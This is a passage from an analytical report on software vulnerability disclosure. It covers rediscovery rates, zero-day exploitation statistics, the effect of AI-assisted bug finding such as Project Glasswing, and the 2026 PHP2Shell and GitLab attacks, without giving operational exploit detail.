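The lifetime estimate of 6.9 years assumes a constant rate of death, which means about 13.5 percent of the surviving exploits would die each year, more than twice the yearly loss of 5.76 percent. The two figures probably disagree because they describe different sets of exploits. Ablon and Bogart's lifetime estimate excluded exploits whose fate was uncertain and those that had stopped working because the vendor had rewritten the code, but their yearly loss calculation counted both kinds as part of the stock. The yearly figure is also a median, so a few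 years with heavy losses hardly affect it. People who cite RAND for a rediscovery rate of "about 6 percent" could get double that from the same study.

A larger problem is that a death in these records means public disclosure, so an exploit still counted as alive if a rival had found the flaw and kept quiet. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's stock with that of a rival state, but could not get one, so they used the public's discoveries as a stand-in. They called this a weak assumption. The overlap between rival agencies' stocks may be higher than the figures they reported, because agencies want similar flaws and search in similar ways. It may also be lower, because a team with a few working exploits for a target has little reason to look for more.

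Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. The type of flaw, the platform, the kind of exploit, and whether the source code was open made no statistically significant difference, though the sample was small. A finder therefore cannot learn much about who else knows a flaw by examining it. Where an exploit came from may be more informative. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders, and seven of those died, after less than a year and a half on average. That is too few to prove anything, but a flaw offered for sale is probably known to more people than one found in-house. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of an exploit's price to scarce supply rather than labour, which suggests that few people hold any given exploit.

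### Why another study found more rediscovery

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from software projects' records of reported bugs. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
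| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The results differ most from RAND's over short periods. Three months after the first report, 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws had a second finder. RAND's figure for 90 days was 0.87 percent.

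Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kinds of flaws recorded. BUSBY kept flaws that it could turn into working exploits for demanding customers, whereas a vendor's records also include shallow bugs that anyone with an automatic testing tool might find. Figures that Herr and colleagues got from Bugcrowd, which runs *bug bounties* (payments for reporting flaws), are consistent with this. Of Bugcrowd's most severe flaws, 16.9 percent had a second finder, compared with 28.1 percent in the next category down.

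The studies also define the second finder differently. RAND required one party to be BUSBY and the other to have disclosed the flaw publicly. Herr and colleagues accepted any two parties, including Google's automatic testing system, and counted from when somebody reported the flaw to the vendor. Bounty hunters and the vendor's staff may be searching the same code at that point.

Their method misses some rediscoveries too. Once a patch is out, a second finder has no reason to report the flaw, and criminals never report theirs. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder of Heartbleed, a severe flaw that a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon discovered within days of each other in 2014. The method also counts some false rediscoveries, because bounty hunters occasionally submit the same bug under several names. Herr and colleagues thought their estimates were more likely too low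 than too high.

Rediscovery may also become rarer as people search a program more thoroughly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Firefox and of Chromium, the code Chrome is built on, used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. It concluded that finding and patching flaws makes it harder for attackers to find others. A secret flaw that remains in well-searched code may therefore be known to fewer people than the average flaw.

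RAND's sample is closer to what an agency holds, and the sample in *Taking Stock* is closer to what a public researcher finds. Someone deciding whether to publish usually has an ordinary flaw of the kind public researchers find and wants to know whether an agency also has it, which neither study measured.

### Many secrets and one secret

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret flaws, and outsiders have a 5.76 percent chance of finding and disclosing each one within a year. If the chances are independent, outsiders have a 99.7 percent chance of finding and disclosing at least one, even though they are unlikely to find any particular one. Similarly, the fact that agencies hold many zero-days doesn't show that they hold a particular one.

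Another problem is that RAND's rate is the share of secret flaws that the public later found, while a publisher needs the share of publicly found flaws that an elite group already held. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that public researchers disclose 5,000 flaws in a year and that six of them were among the agency's 100. The agency has lost 6 percent of its stock, but it already held only 0.12 percent of what the researchers published. That second figure would be higher if it included other agencies' stocks or covered only software that spies care about.

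These estimates can still put a rough ceiling on *p*, the share of elite groups that know a flaw. Averaged over many flaws, *p* cannot be larger than the chance that at least one group knows. *Taking Stock* reports an overall rediscovery rate of 21.9 percent for Android. If that were the chance, the average *p* would be at most 0.219, and it would be that high only if every group knew each flaw that any of them knew. This is below the break-even value of about 0.4 in the invented example, so publishing every flaw would do more harm than publishing none, unless secret rediscovery is about twice as common as reported rediscovery. It might be, especially for flaws that stay unpatched for years.

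Evidence about a particular flaw is much more useful than an average across many flaws. In 2025, Google used threat intelligence to direct Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities, and the agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. According to Google's *A summer of security*, the flaw was "known only to threat actors". The threat intelligence gave Google a reason to make that claim about this particular flaw.

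In another such case, at least two groups had the WinRAR flaw at the same time, before it was patched. RomCom was using it, and *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of the zero-days of 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that a criminal group overlapping with the Russian gang Evil Corp was also using it by mid-July. The two groups may have got it from the same source instead of discovering it separately.

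### Who uses zero-days

Google's analysts count vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available, which is close to this report's definition of a zero-day.

| Zero-days exploited | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| By China-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
| By financially motivated groups | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's analysts could say who was behind 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* reports that 18 of the 42 definitely or probably belonged to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, mostly to governments. State espionage groups accounted for 15 and criminals for the other nine. It was the first year Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state groups.

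A vendor can sell many customers the use of a flaw without telling them what it is, so counting the people who understand the flaw misses some who can attack with it. States used to guard their zero-days closely, but Charrier and colleagues increasingly see separate Chinese groups exploiting the same flaws around the time of disclosure, and infer that the groups share exploits. If so, when one of these groups knows a flaw, several others may know it too.

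Some criminals also know about flaws before publication. An extortion campaign under the name CL0P was using a flaw in Oracle's business software by August 9, 2025, weeks before a patch existed. Middle-tier attackers evidently have some prior knowledge, but nine known cases in a year do not suggest that they have much for most flaws.

These counts are minimums, because analysts can only count attacks that somebody detects. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, which Charrier and colleagues attribute partly to more secure browsers and partly to attackers who hide better. Many routers and security appliances cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder. Even if analysts missed nine zero-days out of ten, the true total for 2025 would be 900, no more than a few percent of the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities added to public databases each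 year.

*Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes a report by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that most of the flaws attackers exploited most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, up from less than half in 2022. This seems to contradict the point above, but the alliance looked at the flaws that attackers ended up using most, and a finder cannot tell on the day of publication which flaws those will be. One early attacker is also enough to make a flaw a zero-day, even if thousands of others learned of it from the disclosure. The finding does show that at least some attackers often know early about the flaws that matter most. A defender who discovers a flaw by investigating an attack knows that *p* is above zero, whereas someone who finds one by reading code usually has no such evidence.

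### States that arrange to know first

Some states do not have to rediscover a flaw, because their laws require companies to report it to them. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies that provide network products in China to report any vulnerability in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Anyone who finds a flaw generally may not publish details before a patch is ready, and may not give an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

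The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw while every system is still open to attack. If it passes reports to the state's hackers, anyone who privately warns a vendor covered by the rule also informs an elite attacker, who can exploit the flaw while the vendor writes a patch. The rule makes this possible but does not prove that it happens. Google's counts for Chinese groups since then, which fell from 12 to 5 and rose again to at least 10, do not show whether it does.

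Attackers can also find new flaws by stealing source code and searching it. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to Chinese spies, the intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code.

In the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw the government has found or keep it for spying and law enforcement. In 2014 the White House cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, published some of the questions they consider, including how badly the government needs the intelligence, how likely somebody else is to discover the flaw, and whether the government would know if somebody else were exploiting it. Officials use the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a flaw they think only the United States can exploit.

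This policy depends on outsiders rarely rediscovering the same flaws, so it conflicts with the claim that attackers already know about them, which requires rediscovery to be common. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concluded that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the National Security Agency's (NSA) stock of flaws. RAND's figures only partly support this conclusion, because the risk of rediscovery accumulates. At 5.76 percent a year, outsiders will have found and disclosed about a quarter of the flaws within five years, and at 13.5 percent about half, so a decision to keep a flaw secret that was right in the first year may be wrong by the fifth.

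There is little direct evidence of how often others find the flaws the NSA keeps secret. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious vulnerabilities in the NSA material that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked, and only one had already appeared in someone else's attacks. Nobody outside the agency knows how well those five represent its stock. The first version of *Taking Stock* estimated that rediscovery of flaws the government kept secret might explain up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues removed the estimate three months later because no public research shows how the government's flaws differ from everyone else's.

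### When everyone searches with the same tools

All the rediscovery rates above come from before 2018, when people found flaws by hand or with simpler automatic tools. In the spring of 2026, maintainers of widely used free software began to report that many volunteers were now searching the same code with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sending in the same bugs.

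In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with an LLM as already public, because they cannot know who else has used the same tool and kept the result to themselves. Others in the thread had seen duplicate discoveries. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups were finding the same flaw during the *embargo*, the period when a finder and a maintainer keep a flaw secret while they prepare the fix. Greg KH (2026) wrote that this was happening within a few days for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs were reported more than once.

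The kernel's documentation soon said that several researchers find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, told contributors that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else had probably found it too, as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reports.

Bagnall's figure of a third is well above the 12.7 percent in *Taking Stock*, but it is one developer's impression of one program. More people searching would also produce more duplicates, even if the tools had not changed. However, ROI AI (2026), which uses AI to find the bugs it reports, replied in the same thread that it had sent about a dozen to one large project and that nobody had yet called any of them a duplicate.

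A model can also find different flaws each time it runs. The security company Aikido ran ten models three times each against 32 recently disclosed flaws (PentesterLab, 2026). Some runs missed bugs that other runs of the same model found, and for most models, three runs together found substantially more than one. A hobbyist who runs a model once is therefore likely to find what many others find, while an agency that can pay for thousands of runs may still collect flaws that nobody else has.

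Bachmeyer's rule is a sensible precaution, but it treats a flaw that others could find as one they have found. Vidstrom's 2002 warning that details *may* already be circulating also lacked evidence that anyone else had found the flaw. Duplicate reports on the same day provide much of that evidence, since they show that other people did find it, and people who don't report what they find can use the same tools.

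If professional criminals are among those people, the balance shifts towards publication. In the invented example, only 2 percent of the middle tier knew the flaw beforehand. If 30 percent had known and everything else stayed the same, harm would be 2,500 under silence and 1,050 with publication, a fall of 58 percent instead of 17. Bagnall was wary of acting on this too quickly, because LLMs also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. He thought this made it more important for everyone to release their fixes at the same time.

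## What happens to attacks after a vulnerability is published

Once a flaw is public, attackers who had never heard of it can start using it. Researchers have tried to measure this effect, but they can rarely count attackers directly, so they count recorded evidence of attacks, such as malicious files, blocked requests or flaws with at least one reported attack. Any of these counts can rise while the number of attackers stays the same.

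### Eighteen zero-days on 11 million computers

Zero-day attacks are hard to study because defenders do not know what to look for while the attacks are happening. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013, first presented in 2012) searched old records instead. Since February 2008, the antivirus company Symantec had logged the program files that consenting customers downloaded, whether or not the files looked dangerous. The log held 32 billion reports about some 300 million files on 11 million computers in ordinary use.

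Bilge and Dumitras worked backwards from disclosed vulnerabilities in Windows and Windows software. They looked up which viruses and worms exploited each flaw, then found the exact files that Symantec's antivirus had detected under those names. They searched the log for the earliest appearance of each file. If a customer had downloaded one before the flaw was disclosed, there had been a zero-day attack.

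Researchers found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. For 11 of them, nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, by Dumitraș, gives a median of eight months and a range from 19 days to 30 months. The true durations may be longer, because an attack could have begun before any of its files reached a Symantec customer.

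For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The Conficker worm, one of the three exceptions, infected about 370,000 machines and went undetected for more than two months.

After disclosure, Symantec's systems recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day exploiting these flaws. At the top of that range, attacks rose roughly 100,000-fold. Bilge and Dumitras also found that exploits appeared within 30 days of disclosure for 42 percent of a larger set of vulnerabilities.

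Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. Before publication, a few attackers had most of a year to exploit each flaw undisturbed, which is what Weld Pond feared. After publication, attacks of some kind became far more common, as Ranum had warned.

The 18 flaws are probably not typical of what elite attackers use. Symantec's own analysts had listed 43 zero-days for the same four years, and the search missed most of them. It was poor at detecting attacks through websites, exploits hidden in files other than programs, and attacks on a few chosen targets. It could easily miss a spy agency that sends a doctored document to one ministry.

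### Why more files need not mean more attackers or more harm

The sharp rise was in the number of *variants*, meaning distinct files that exploit a flaw. Criminals often repackage the same malicious program so that antivirus software does not recognise it, and each new package counts as another variant. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain a rise of five orders of magnitude. They thought it more likely that writers of other malicious programs had copied exploits known to work.

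Under either explanation, the number of variants doesn't show how many people were involved. A gang whose server repackages its program for every victim could add 5,000 variants a day. If 5,000 script kiddies download one tool and run it unchanged, they may add only one variant between them. The count therefore exaggerates some increases in the number of attackers and misses others.

The number of malware variants is a poor measure of harm. Many of the files that appear after disclosure reach computers whose owners have installed the patch or whose antivirus software stops the attack, yet each variant counts the same as one that copies a defence ministry's mail for two years.

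Bilge and Dumitras probably missed a larger share of the attacks before disclosure than of those after it, because they could trace only files that Symantec's antivirus detected at some point. If an attacker used a file on one target and never again, Symantec may never have detected it. Careful attackers are the most likely to work this way. The undercount would have to be enormous to explain the largest increases in attacks after disclosure, but it could account for a good part of the smaller ones.

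### Patches, private sales and exploit code

Three other studies counted attacks instead of files. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) compared secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. When a patch was the first public sign of a flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, summarises their result as a short-run rise in attacks after both disclosure and patch release.

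A patch can reveal a flaw to attackers because it shows which part of the program has changed. Telling only the vendor about a flaw therefore delays publication rather than preventing it, unless the vendor never fixes the flaw. For most flaws, the practical choice is how and when to publish, and the next two studies compare those options.

Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) studied programmes that buy flaws from researchers and pass them privately to the vendor. Using two years of alerts from intrusion-detection systems, they found that flaws handled this way attracted fewer attacks, and that those attacks spread less widely. The programmes choose which flaws to buy, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

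Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks spread faster and more widely after full disclosure, but found no increase in their total volume. Full disclosure had a larger effect when many vulnerabilities came out together, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all.

Full disclosure can cause more harm even if the total number of attacks stays the same, because it moves attacks to the period when the formula's exposure term is highest. Many more systems are unpatched in the first week than a year later, so more of the early attacks succeed.

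The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, estimated that attackers get a 47-day head start on defenders when exploit code comes out before a patch. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to patch first, so it had a commercial interest in showing that attackers are ahead. The estimate also covers only the length of the head start, not how many attackers used it or what they did with it.

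### What happened when thirteen firms disclosed far more flaws

All these studies follow flaws that people would have published anyway. A sudden increase in published flaws in 2026 made it possible to study whether attacks rise with disclosures. In April the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared what happened to the flaws of 13 of these firms, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with what happened to those of firms without access.

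Mosk used two comparison groups. The main one was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The other was 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. Some of the 26 may have gained access in June, so he used their data only up to May. He compared changes, which removes any constant difference between the groups. He assumed that the groups would have continued to grow at similar rates without Mythos.

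Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws a month for each firm, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do serious damage rose even faster. The Glasswing firms' own security teams found about four flaws a month per firm before access and 32 afterwards.

The size of the increase depends on the comparison. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40 percent, but that estimate is less certain and covers just the first two months. Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February. When Mosk allowed for this, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from 120 percent to about 63 percent. The effects of the two models are hard to separate because some Glasswing firms were already using Mythos in March.

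Mosk used two catalogues of flaws with reported attacks, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and one from the security firm VulnCheck. He also used four collections of public exploit code.

| Change at the Glasswing firms | Relative to Chinese firms | Relative to large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws disclosed | up about 120% | up about 40%, less certain |
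| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | no clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | no clear change | down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | down 0.8 points, from 1.2% | down 0.9 points, from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | too few Chinese cases | no clear change |
| Number with public exploit code within three months | rose less than disclosures | up about two-thirds |

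Mosk attributes the falling shares to dilution rather than to the firms becoming safer. The 13 firms together disclosed about 343 flaws a month before the launch and about 675 a month in April and May. In both periods, attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's flaws within three months of publication, so the exploited share fell from 1.9 percent to 1.0 percent.

Dilution is particularly likely for zero-days. Companies often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a model that reads code finds mostly flaws that nobody is exploiting. Adding many of these unexploited flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share without stopping any attacks. If Mythos had let the firms fix flaws that attackers were about to use, the *number* of zero-days should eventually fall, but it had not yet done so. Mosk thinks it may be too early to tell, since attackers had probably developed most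 of that summer's zero-days before the launch.

Public exploit code, much of which researchers write as a demonstration, rose in step with disclosures at the Glasswing firms when Mosk compared them with the large non-Chinese firms. There was no detectable rise in exploited flaws, even though a widely used scoring system rated the added flaws just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return.

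He warns that with numbers this small, he can rule out only large changes. For all flaws exploited within three months, his standard errors imply a 95 percent range from a fall of about 68 percent to a rise of about 38 percent, which excludes a doubling. The flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure are the most relevant to the effect of publication. Their range runs from a fall of about 78 percent to a rise of about 190 percent, so publication could have almost tripled their number without the study detecting it.

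The two comparison groups also have different weaknesses. The first report of an attack on a Chinese product typically comes 175 days after the vulnerability is published, while for Glasswing firms it comes on the day of publication. A three-month window therefore misses many attacks on Chinese products. Attacks on the large non-Chinese firms come to light about as quickly as attacks on the Glasswing firms, so these firms are the better comparison for exploitation, but only two months of their data fall after the launch. Both comparisons include only 13 Glasswing firms, and Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws that were exploited "suggestive rather than established".

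Mosk's result is consistent with the large increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found. Mosk counts a flaw once, whether one group attacks it or ten thousand do. Bilge and Dumitras started with flaws that attackers were already using and counted the malicious files that followed. Attackers may ignore nearly all the flaws that researchers publish and attack a handful very heavily. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, is a familiar example of a heavily attacked flaw.

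Mosk's data also allow a rough check of the claim that attackers already know about flaws before they are published. Of the roughly 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, about 1,600 had a reported attack by late October 2026. For around 700 of these, the first report dates from the day of publication or earlier. That means about 0.7 percent of published flaws show evidence of prior use, though this figure, like Google's counts of zero-days, misses attacks that nobody detected.

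### PHP2Shell

Mosk's comparison of how many flaws attackers exploited covers only flaws published by May 2026. A run of critical disclosures in October led some people to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. The two best-known cases involved PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites, and GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build code.

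The PHP case, which researchers named PHP2Shell, involved two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. The finders and PHP's developers had planned to announce the flaws on October 22, but a forum post revealed their existence two days early. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), the post gave the flaws' identifiers, a severity score and the planned date, but not how they worked. PHP's developers then moved their fix up by a day.

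Two security companies published detailed records of the first attacks. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers a small set of *honeypots*, decoy servers meant to attract attackers. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) covers 1,730 sensors that 771 organisations run to block attacks.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20 | A forum post reveals that the flaws exist |
| October 20, 19:33 | PHP announces a fix for the next day |
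| October 20, 21:57 | OffSeq's honeypots receive the first request resembling an exploit |
| October 21, 10:37 | A CrowdSec sensor blocks its first request |
| October 21, 13:34 | The official records of the two flaws appear |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| October 24 | Attackers run commands on a researcher's honeypots |
| October 26 | CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

Attempts began about sixteen hours before the patch. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other companies also saw attempts before the fix came out. It is less clear what information the first attackers had. CrowdSec says that technical details and a sample exploit leaked on October 20, while The Hacker News describes a leak with no technical content. If The Hacker News is right, whoever sent the first requests either worked out the flaw within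 hours or had learned about it some other way. OffSeq's honeypots imitate a server too simply for anyone to break into, so they could record an attempt but not show whether it would have worked.

Successful attacks took longer to confirm. Palo Alto Networks' research team linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell on October 23 but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm the connection (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The first solid evidence came from Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, whose honeypots recorded attackers running 35 commands on October 24. Karimi warned that his servers had an unusual setup that made the attack easier (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). By October 29 the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations (Greig, 2026,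 *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*).

The most serious claim, which the Israeli security company Dream reported on October 26, is that a suspected Chinese group took full control of 25 servers. The group used PHP2Shell to run commands on firewalls, then exploited a second flaw, in Linux, to complete the takeover. Two of the machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Arghire's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026). Greig reports that Dream recovered a variant of the exploit that the attacker had written specifically for this make of firewall, with separate settings for different versions. The attacker also had help from AI, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

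The link to China and the number of servers both depend on one company's account. But a tailor-made exploit is well beyond what mass attackers can do. Dream published its account six days after the leak, so the group either worked very fast or already knew about the flaw before the leak.

Ordinary attackers had much less success. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but VulnCheck found that very few were genuine. By October 25 no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. But Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers had still not been updated two weeks after the fix. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November researchers described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. Exposure had fallen, but attackers with a reliable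 exploit would still have had many targets.

### GitLab, and what October changed

In September, attackers began exploiting a GitLab flaw one day after it was disclosed, which let them read files on GitLab servers (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). In October, GitLab had to patch two flaws with the maximum severity score. Customers who had installed the October 12 fixes needed another update for the second flaw (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026).

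The best-known target was Alpine Linux, a free operating system whose developers run their own GitLab server. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers exploited the flaw, but The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) describes only an attempt. Alpine's developers rebuilt the server. They also found that updating GitLab had not protected them, because the flaw was in their copy of Ruby, the programming language GitLab depends on. Neither report identifies the attacker.

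October gives little reason to abandon Mosk's finding. PHP and GitLab are not among his 13 firms, and two famous cases are weak evidence about an average over thousands of flaws. PHP2Shell also fits his pattern, since much supposed exploit code appeared but few successful attacks followed. But his study covers a period when attackers did not have Mythos or anything close to it, and he expects the outcome to depend on both sides' abilities once they do.

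The speed of the attacks is more worrying. In the data from 2008 to 2011, fewer than half of the flaws had an exploit in use within 30 days, but in these recent cases attackers needed a day or less. The comparison exaggerates the change, since the recent cases became news partly because they were fast. Even so, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found across a wider set of flaws that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If attackers start within hours, an owner who patches in a week is exposed to many more attackers than before.

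### Who carries out the additional attacks

The older studies give only indirect evidence that the extra attacks come from mass attackers, who are the most numerous and know the least beforehand. Before disclosure, most of the 18 zero-days reached very few computers, which suggests careful attackers with chosen targets. The attacks behind the many new files that appeared afterwards look much less selective. But Bilge and Dumitras attributed those files to people building proven exploits into other malicious programs, and a person who can do that belongs to the middle tier. Mass attackers may have run some of those programs, but the data do not distinguish the people who ran them from the people who wrote them.

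CrowdSec's data come closer to an answer because the company checked what each internet address had done before. It recorded 1,187 addresses sending PHP2Shell requests between October 21 and 25 and sorted 1,161 of them into four phases.

| Phase | New addresses | Had attacked an earlier flaw, React2Shell | What CrowdSec saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 10:37 to 16:25 | 72 | 40% | quiet probing, mostly of single sensors |
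| October 21, 16:25, to October 22, 10:00 | 238 | not given | steady scanning for the easier flaw |
| October 22, 10:00 to 15:00 | 405 | 72% | one known fleet changing targets |
| October 22, 15:00, to October 25 | 446 | 6% | routine scanning by a different crowd |

More than a third of the addresses appeared during the five-hour third phase. CrowdSec concluded that nearly all of these belonged to a single fleet of machines, because most had attacked React2Shell, a flaw in popular web software, within the previous 90 days. A fleet like this may have one operator, so a sudden rise in attacking addresses could come from one well-equipped professional reacting to the news rather than from many new attackers.

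The last phase looks more like the long tail. Hardly any of its 446 addresses had attacked React2Shell, and 30 percent were new to CrowdSec's network. But after a burst that lasted roughly a day following publication, new attackers arrived at about the same rate as before it. About 130 new addresses appeared each day over the weekend, or between five and six an hour. CrowdSec had blocked 17 addresses in the three hours or so before the official records came out, or about five an hour. That earlier rate is an imperfect baseline, because the leak had already happened.

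Few of these visitors could have done any damage. Half of the 1,187 addresses sent a single request in five days, and the known methods need several requests to the same server. Only 24 addresses, or 2 percent, sent ten or more requests to one sensor. Dream's suspected state group had the best-documented success. Another state may also have been looking for targets, since *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports worldwide scanning by suspected North Korean hackers.

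PHP2Shell therefore suggests that weak attackers can make many of the extra attempts while stronger ones do most of the harm. The evidence covers one case over five days and comes from CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks. Spies also avoid scanning that is easy to detect, so CrowdSec's sensors would tend to miss them.

In this case the weak attackers had no tool that worked. With React2Shell, 27 times as many addresses were attacking on the sixth day as on the second. CrowdSec expects a similar surge for PHP2Shell within days if somebody publishes an exploit that works on ordinary servers. Such a surge would not prove that the new attackers came from the long tail, because a few fleets like the one of October 22 could produce much of the increase. To find out, researchers would have to group the addresses by operator and check which attacks succeeded, and none of these studies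 did both.

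## Why published knowledge is often not enough

Within days of the PHP2Shell leak, anyone could read about the flaws, but very few people could use them. In the formula for the harm from publication, *a* is the share of newly informed attackers who can act on the knowledge. Its value depends on how many attackers get through each step between reading about a flaw and doing harm with it.

### Five steps from reading to harm

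An attacker has to understand a published flaw, build a reliable exploit, find systems to use it on, and avoid detection long enough to turn access into money, information or damage.

A public notice usually names the product and the kind of flaw, but often leaves out the exact input that triggers it. Professionals routinely work that detail out from the patch, but most mass attackers cannot, so they can't exploit the flaw unless somebody gives them instructions.

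The exploit then has to work on other people's machines. Early exploits often crash the target program instead of taking control of it, or work only on the version their author tested. Many middle-tier attackers give up at this point if the flaw is hard to exploit reliably. The exploit tailored to firewalls in the PHP2Shell case shows how much work it can take to turn a demonstration into a usable weapon.

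The need to find targets stops few attackers if the flawed program can be reached from the internet, because a scanner can find exposed machines automatically. Targets are harder to find if the program runs inside an office network, where the attacker first needs a way in. Finding a target can stop elite attackers too. A spy who wants one ministry's mail gains nothing from a flaw in software the ministry doesn't use, while a criminal who will take any victim can look wherever the software is used.

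How long an attacker must avoid detection depends on the aim. A vandal needs a few minutes to deface a website, an extortion gang may need days to find its victim's essential files, and a spy may want years. Mass attackers are likely to fail at slow attacks because security software recognises the well-known tools they use.

Breaking into a system doesn't benefit an attacker by itself, either. A thief with stolen card numbers needs buyers, and an extortionist has to negotiate, collect the payment and launder it. Many mass attackers have no way to do this. Spies need people who can read the language of the stolen documents and judge which ones matter.

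### What a document leaves out

Attackers can learn some of what they need from a text. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which people have not fully put into words and perhaps cannot. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is an example. Know-how is this kind of practised skill together with the organisation needed to apply it.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined whether a country could build a nuclear bomb from documents alone in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). By 1943 physicists had the basic idea, and some expected the rest to be easy. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought anyone with enough plutonium would find the bomb obvious to assemble. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed in 1942 that about six people could solve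 the theoretical problems. Within three years of its founding, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems turned out to be practical ones in engineering and metalworking.

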